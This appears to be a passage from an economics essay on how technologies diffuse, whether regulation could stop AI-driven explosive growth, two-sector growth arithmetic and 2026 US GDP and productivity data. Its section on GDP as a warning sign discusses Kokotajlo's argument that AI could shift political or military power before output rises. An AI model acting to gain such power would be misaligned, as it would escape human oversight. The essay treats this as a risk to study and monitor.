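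*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends this work to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of countries' adoption dates, a measure of how far apart they were.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay, years | Standard deviation, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 61 |
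| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 37 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 21 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 22 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 10 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 1 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 4 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 2 |

The averages combine the time until a technology is good enough to use with the time it takes to spread between countries. Electric vehicles have an average delay of 37 years but a standard deviation of only one year. The 21 countries in the data started using them at almost the same time, so most of those 37 years must have passed while batteries improved. Some countries, however, started using spindles generations after others. Countries now start using new technologies much closer together, but a technology that needs a lot of hardware can still take decades to mature. AI software may therefore spread like the internet while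 robots take longer.

Adopting a technology early is also different from using it heavily. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich ones. They put internet use at 44 percent of the rich-country level. Their figure for 4G networks is 135 percent, but it is based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in the use of a technology closed by about 4 percent a year, which would halve them in 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

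### AI arrived everywhere at once, but use is uneven

People all over the world could use AI chatbots within months of their release. Microsoft estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The Global North is roughly the rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

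| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Gap, percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. At its recent pace, the South would need four to five years to reach the North's current level. That is a very short delay compared with those for steam or electricity, though the figures only measure whether people use AI at all.

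Infrastructure explains part of the gap. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* reports Microsoft's findings that internet access is 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South, and that the figures for basic digital skills are 70.1 and 48.2 percent. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists poor data, weak management and weak institutions as obstacles. Better software can remove some other barriers quickly. Since 2024, the gap between AI models' test scores in English and in 14 other languages has shrunk from about 10 points to less than one, and use has grown quickly in Japan, South Korea and Thailand.

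Microsoft's figures come from data its own software collects, adjusted for countries where fewer people use that software, so the levels may be wrong by several points. Someone who asked one question also counts the same as someone who uses AI all day. The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies but ranked only 21st in early 2026, with 31.3 percent, so the share of people who have tried AI is evidently a poor measure of a country's place in the AI economy.

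### What the British state could and could not stop

Eighteenth-century Britain could tax and borrow better than most of its rivals, but it spent the money mainly on war. Some of this spending helped industry by accident. John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon also made accurate cylinders for Watt's steam engines, and the navy protected the trade routes that brought in cotton and took out cloth. Parliament also hindered industry by banning most printed cotton cloth from 1721 to 1774 to protect wool and silk makers.

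The state clearly sped up mechanisation when it sided with mill owners against their workers. Textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. In 1812, Parliament made it a capital offence to break stocking or lace frames. Few of the workers could vote, but people who lose their jobs to AI can in many countries, so a modern democracy may be less willing to force through a change that hurts them. It can also offer them benefits and training on a scale that no government could afford in 1812, which might make them less opposed to the change.

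Britain tried and failed to keep its techniques at home. It forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export many machines, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and drawings. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill as an apprentice, sailed for America in 1789 and soon had spinning machines working in Rhode Island. Erdil and Besiroglu, citing the historian David Jeremy, report that the government came to see the bans as futile and had repealed them by the 1840s. Industry still took decades to spread, so other obstacles must have mattered more than the bans.

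American restrictions on chip exports have a similar purpose. They forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but, as LaC News24 notes, do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. Controls on hardware may work better now than they did then, because a good mechanic could copy a spinning machine after seeing one, while no single engineer can reproduce an advanced chip factory, though software and skilled people still cross borders easily.

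### The power to fund, license and halt

Governments today can support a new technology on a much larger scale. The American federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, nearly ten times what the four largest data-centre companies plan to invest in 2026. It could pay for power stations, research and training, or guarantee to buy the companies' products. Kishtainy argues that governments could steer AI towards uses that create work for people, but have so far left the choice mostly to companies.

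Capable states can also slow AI down. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale or order them off the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Britain's government had no comparable power over spinning machines. But the EU accounts for only about a sixth of world output, and a company could withhold a model from Europe and sell it elsewhere.

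Control of the electricity grid may have a more immediate effect. Texas has paused approvals for connecting data centres to its grid, which could delay projects there whatever software they would run. Developers can go to another state or build their own generators, but both take time and money. The federal government has chosen a much weaker approach. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it restrains them only while they choose to comply.

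Rules do not always reduce growth. From 1833, Britain sent inspectors into textile mills to enforce limits on child labour, and output grew faster in the following decades than before. Clear rules might similarly make hospitals and banks more willing to use AI. But requiring a person to approve every decision would keep part of the work at human speed.

### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

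Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and by "unlikely" they mean a probability of 10 to 33 percent. They take the possibility seriously because advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which are easy for governments to find. Governments could limit the largest training runs, forbid AI in certain jobs, or use copyright law to restrict training data.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to weaken, partly because of rivalry between states. A government that fears another country will gain a military or economic lead has a strong reason to let its own companies keep developing AI, and to doubt that other countries will keep their promises. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread international agreements slowed but did not stop. They think the regulation of nuclear power is a worse guide because countries had much less to gain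 from nuclear power.

The second is that restricted systems get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Combined with the falling price of computation, this would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to between $6,000 and $350,000 after ten years. A limit on large data centres would then no longer cover much of what it once did. The estimates for algorithms come from image recognition, though, and may not hold for a decade or for all kinds of AI.

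Rivalry is a better argument against a worldwide ban on developing AI than against rules on how people may use it. A government can race to build military AI and still keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals. Such rules could greatly limit growth. If σ is one third, the earlier bottleneck formula implies that reserving a quarter of all tasks for people would limit the gain from automating the rest to about eightfold. At 30 percent growth a year, output would reach that limit in eight years.

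Regulation could also keep growth below 30 percent a year by slowing AI. If AI eventually raises output a hundredfold, growth would average nearly 30 percent a year if the increase took 18 years, but just under 10 percent if it took 50. Governments would not have to agree on a permanent ban, but enough of the large economies would have to delay AI for decades, even though their rivals could gain by going faster.

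## How soon would a fast-growing AI sector show in the growth of the whole economy?

A new technology would add little to total growth at first, even if no government delayed it, because it starts as a small part of the economy, as machine-made cotton did in Britain. How long it stays too small to notice depends on its initial size and how much faster it grows than the rest of the economy.

### How long a new sector takes to overtake the old one

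Suppose an economy has an old sector of size O, which grows at the rate g_old, and a new sector of size N, which grows at the rate g_new. The ratio of new to old then grows at the difference between the two rates, and the sectors are the same size after T years, where

T = ln(O / N) / (g_new − g_old)

If the new sector starts with 2 percent of output, O/N is 98/2, or 49, and ln 49 is 3.89. The growth of the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output. Compared with an economy that had only the old sector, the new one therefore adds

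extra growth = new sector's share × (g_new − g_old)

The table compares industry in a farming economy with two possible new sectors in a modern one. Each starts with 2 percent of output.

| Growth of the new and old sectors, percent a year | 3 and 0.2 | 5 and 2.5 | 30 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, percentage points | 2.8 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Years until the new sector is half the economy | 139 | 156 | 14 |
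| Extra growth at the start, percentage points | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Years until extra growth reaches 1 point | 118 | 139 | 2 |

The formula treats growth as continuous. If growth compounds once a year instead, the 14 years become 16.

A sector growing at 5 percent today takes longer to become half the economy than one growing at 3 percent would have in a farming economy, because the old sector also grows faster today. At 3 percent, the new sector would need 778 years today. A higher starting growth rate for the economy therefore does not shorten a transition by itself. AI could become half the economy in 14 years only because the example assumes that it grows at 30 percent. A higher starting rate brings an explosion closer in the feedback models discussed earlier, but in those models the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Here both sectors grow at constant rates.

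Paul Christiano gave a faster example in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If an automated part of the economy doubled every one to two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth once it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points one to two years later. A sector that doubles every 18 months takes about four years to grow from 2 percent of output to 10 percent. Total growth would therefore rise from slightly above normal to about 10 percent a year in five or six years.

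Christiano still considered a fast "takeoff" unlikely. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if it skips the four-year doubling (Kokotajlo 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*). The two-sector model supports his view, because with the rest of the economy growing at 2.5 percent a year, the automated sector would have to double about every seven months or faster for world output to skip the four-year doubling.

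### Falling prices can keep the sector small

These calculations assume that prices in the two sectors do not change relative to each other. But a sector's share of output is its share of spending, and goods that become abundant usually become cheap. How much the price falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution from the bottleneck argument. When the quantity of the new good rises by 1 percent relative to the old, its relative price falls by 1/σ percent, so

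growth of relative spending = (1 − 1/σ) × (g_new − g_old)

The growth rates on the right now refer to quantities. If σ is 2, spending shifts at half the speed, and the 14 years in the table become 28. If σ is 1, the price falls as fast as the quantity rises, so the sector stays at 2 percent of the economy and adds 0.55 points to growth however long it grows at 30 percent. If σ is below 1, the sector's share shrinks. The factor 1 − 1/σ is the transition parameter in Hanson's model. He estimates it at 0.094 for the shift to industry, and with that value the 14 years become about 150.

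Computing has behaved roughly as if σ were 1. Jones shows that information technology's share of American output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985, even though computers have spread everywhere. He attributes the steady share to rapidly falling prices.

Prices in AI seem to be falling even faster. The newsletter Import AI, in *AI oversight is difficult*, quotes an estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year, a 27-fold increase. If revenue had doubled that year, the price of a given amount of AI capability would have fallen by 93 percent.

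With prices falling this fast, the sector's contribution to growth depends heavily on which year's prices one uses. Suppose AI makes up 0.1 percent of an economy's output, and over a year its quantity rises 27-fold while its share of spending doubles to 0.2 percent. The additional AI output is worth 2.6 percent of the economy at the old prices but less than 0.2 percent at the new ones. The old prices exaggerate the benefit, because people would not have bought most of this output at what it used to cost. American statisticians average the two methods, which here would give growth of about 1.4 percent, but their price indices probably capture only a small part of such a change in quality.

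### How many years before anyone could tell?

Even if AI does add to measured growth, the increase has to stand out from booms and recessions. Suppose that growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 2 percentage points. The average of n years then has a standard error of

standard error = 2 / √n

For five years, this is about 0.9 points. A rise of 2 points in the underlying growth rate would be 2.2 standard errors, barely above the conventional threshold of 1.96, and if chance happened to lower growth a little in those years, the rise would fall below it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise, an observer needs

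years needed = (2.8 × 2 / rise in percentage points)²

The number 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80 percent chance.

| Lasting rise in growth, percentage points | Full years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

The table assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the previous year's. Both assumptions are optimistic. Booms and recessions last for several years, so five good years in a row are weaker evidence of a higher average than they would be if the years were independent.

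If an AI sector starts at 2 percent of output and grows 30 percent a year, the whole economy's growth averages about 2 percentage points above normal from the third year to the seventh. A five-year average would therefore only just reveal the change at the end of the seventh year, when the sector would make up 12 percent of output and add 3.4 points to growth. Statistical proof from GDP would come late, but still well before AI made up half the economy.

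### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo saw

The first economists lived through the beginning of the Industrial Revolution but did not foresee lasting growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after Watt's patent. His famous example of rising productivity is a workshop where ten people divide the work of making pins, not a steam-powered mill. He knew that Britain had become richer over the previous century, but he expected every country to stop growing once it had all the wealth its land and position allowed. When Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, coal was already easing the limits he described.

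David Ricardo had seen much more of industry by 1817, when he published *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, but he still expected a growing population to push farming onto worse land until food became expensive, profits vanished and growth stopped. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery, conceding that machines could harm workers, but he did not conclude that they would free the economy from its dependence on land.

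Better statistics would not have helped contemporaries much. British output growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points between 1700–60 and 1770–1800. If growth varied by 2 points from year to year, an observer would have needed almost a century to detect the rise, and harvests probably made growth vary by more than that. Output per worker and real earnings hardly grew between 1800 and 1830, so even someone with perfect figures for living standards would have had little reason to think Ricardo wrong.

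### Would GDP give any warning?

A modern economist has quarterly figures and could notice a large acceleration much sooner. Kokotajlo argues that this might still be too late, because the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come years before growth picks up. To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political or military power may take less time. A single AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction might be able to afford it. Rival governments could also keep their best systems for themselves.

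Regulation could similarly keep advances in AI's abilities from raising GDP. A forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, discusses the possibility that governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist without making most people richer.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but in his reading of the data, world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. Anyone using world output to judge whether the balance of power was changing would have noticed the change more than a century late.

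A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The table gives the commenter's figures for population growth, which roughly tracks output growth in a Malthusian economy.

| Population growth, percent a year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
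| Spain | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| World | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast by earlier standards. Growth at that rate over the 6,000 years before the year 1000 would have multiplied the population more than 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates imply that it grew about 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown at similar rates in several earlier centuries, and that an observer could not have been confident of a change until around 1700. But he accepted that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his argument less than he had thought.

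In the commenter's modern equivalent of the episode, American output would double in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer as cautious as Kokotajlo's would recognise the new growth rate only at the end. Kokotajlo suggested that if this followed a pandemic or an economic crisis, economists could respectably call it a recovery until about the fifth year of the second doubling.

That seems too pessimistic about modern statistics. A doubling in 15 years means growth of 4.7 percent a year, about 2 percentage points above the American norm, which an observer would probably detect in six to eight years. A doubling in seven years means growth of more than 10 percent a year. Also, a recovery only returns output to its old trend. If a crisis had left output 10 percent below trend, growth of 10 percent a year would carry it past the trend in less than two years, and economists could no longer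 explain the growth as a recovery.

Kokotajlo's main point would still apply if the statistics were better. If AI can change who holds power before it changes how much the world produces, even a perfect measure of output would give no warning. He concedes that output could change first. He considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better signal than world output, but still not a great one.

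### American growth in 2026

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which means it rose by 1.1 percent in three months. That was the highest rate in three years, HeadTopics reports in *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). But the rate had been only 2.1 percent in the first quarter and 2.2 percent in the second, so it averaged 2.9 percent over the nine months. According to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), the economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, and in September the Federal Reserve projected 2.3 percent for 2026.

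The Bureau also revises its quarterly figures. It had first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the Bureau later raised to 2.2 percent. Revisions of this size are as large as any effect that AI is likely to have had so far.

Software led the upward revision to US investment in the third quarter, mainly because government statisticians had changed their estimates of software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If companies spend the same amount on software but statisticians lower their estimate of its price, measured output rises. How statisticians treat falling prices can therefore change measured growth for the whole economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis may revise the figure again in its next estimate, due on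 23 December.

### Building AI and using it

AI is probably already raising American growth, but mostly because companies are building data centres. HeadTopics reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent, the third quarter in a row above 10 percent. Such investment is roughly 14 percent of American output, so it added about 3 percentage points to growth before subtracting imported equipment. The four largest data-centre companies spent $239 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, equal to about 1 percent of American output, though part of the money went abroad.

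This source of growth lasts only while investment keeps rising, because constant annual spending, however large, adds to the level of output but not to its growth. HeadTopics reports that economists warn the investment boom may slow as investors look more critically at the value of AI companies. Consumer spending also grew quickly, at 4.2 percent, but most of the increase came from rich households, whose wealth had risen with the stock market before AI shares fell.

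Data centres add to output a second time when companies use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compares the rent for a large rack of AI servers, $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with operating costs of only about $0.2 million, so almost all of the rent counts as output of the company that owns the rack. For the first half of 2025, adding up each industry's output gave AI a noticeably larger role in growth than counting investment alone. But GDP overstates how much of this rent is lasting income, because it does not subtract the value that AI chips lose as they become outdated within a few years.

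When a bank rents the servers, its contribution to GDP falls by the rent unless they help it produce more or cut other costs. A lasting effect of AI on growth should therefore appear in productivity. American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That estimate came out before the upward revision to GDP and may rise too.

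Over a longer period, productivity growth rose from 1.5 percent a year in 2007–19 to 2.2 percent since the end of 2019. The faster growth began three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. If annual productivity growth varies as much as output growth does in the earlier example, the 0.7-point difference is less than one standard error. Productivity also grew faster during the computer boom of 1995–2004.

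The Tribune also reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect a fall if AI had started to replace workers, but the share had been falling since long before chatbots.

### More revenue and more code

The AI companies are growing much faster than the economy. Axios, citing unnamed sources, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Reuters, citing one source, puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If both figures are right, their combined revenue equals about 0.1 percent of world output.

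If their revenue tripled every year while world output grew by 5 percent in money terms, they would reach 2 percent of world output in less than three years and equal the rest of the economy in six to seven years. No industry near that size has kept up such a pace. But a share of 0.1 percent is weak evidence against an early acceleration, because at very fast growth rates the starting size changes the timing by only a few years.

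Companies' use of AI is growing more steadily. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, the share would take nearly five more years to reach half. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as one that has reorganised around it.

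AI should have raised output first in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. The bottleneck argument predicts this pattern. If coding had been about 36 percent of the work, and the rest (deciding what to build, testing it and finding users) took as long as before, developers who wrote code 2.8 times as fast would finish 30 percent more releases.

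So far, American growth has not measurably departed from its earlier trend. Faster productivity growth since 2019 and the strong third quarter could be the start of an acceleration, but they could also reflect an investment boom and luck. If output kept growing at 4.3 percent a year, 2 points above the Federal Reserve's projection, it could take until the mid-2030s to tell from GDP alone that the growth rate had changed. Growth of 10 percent would be obvious within a year or two, but no American figure is close to that.
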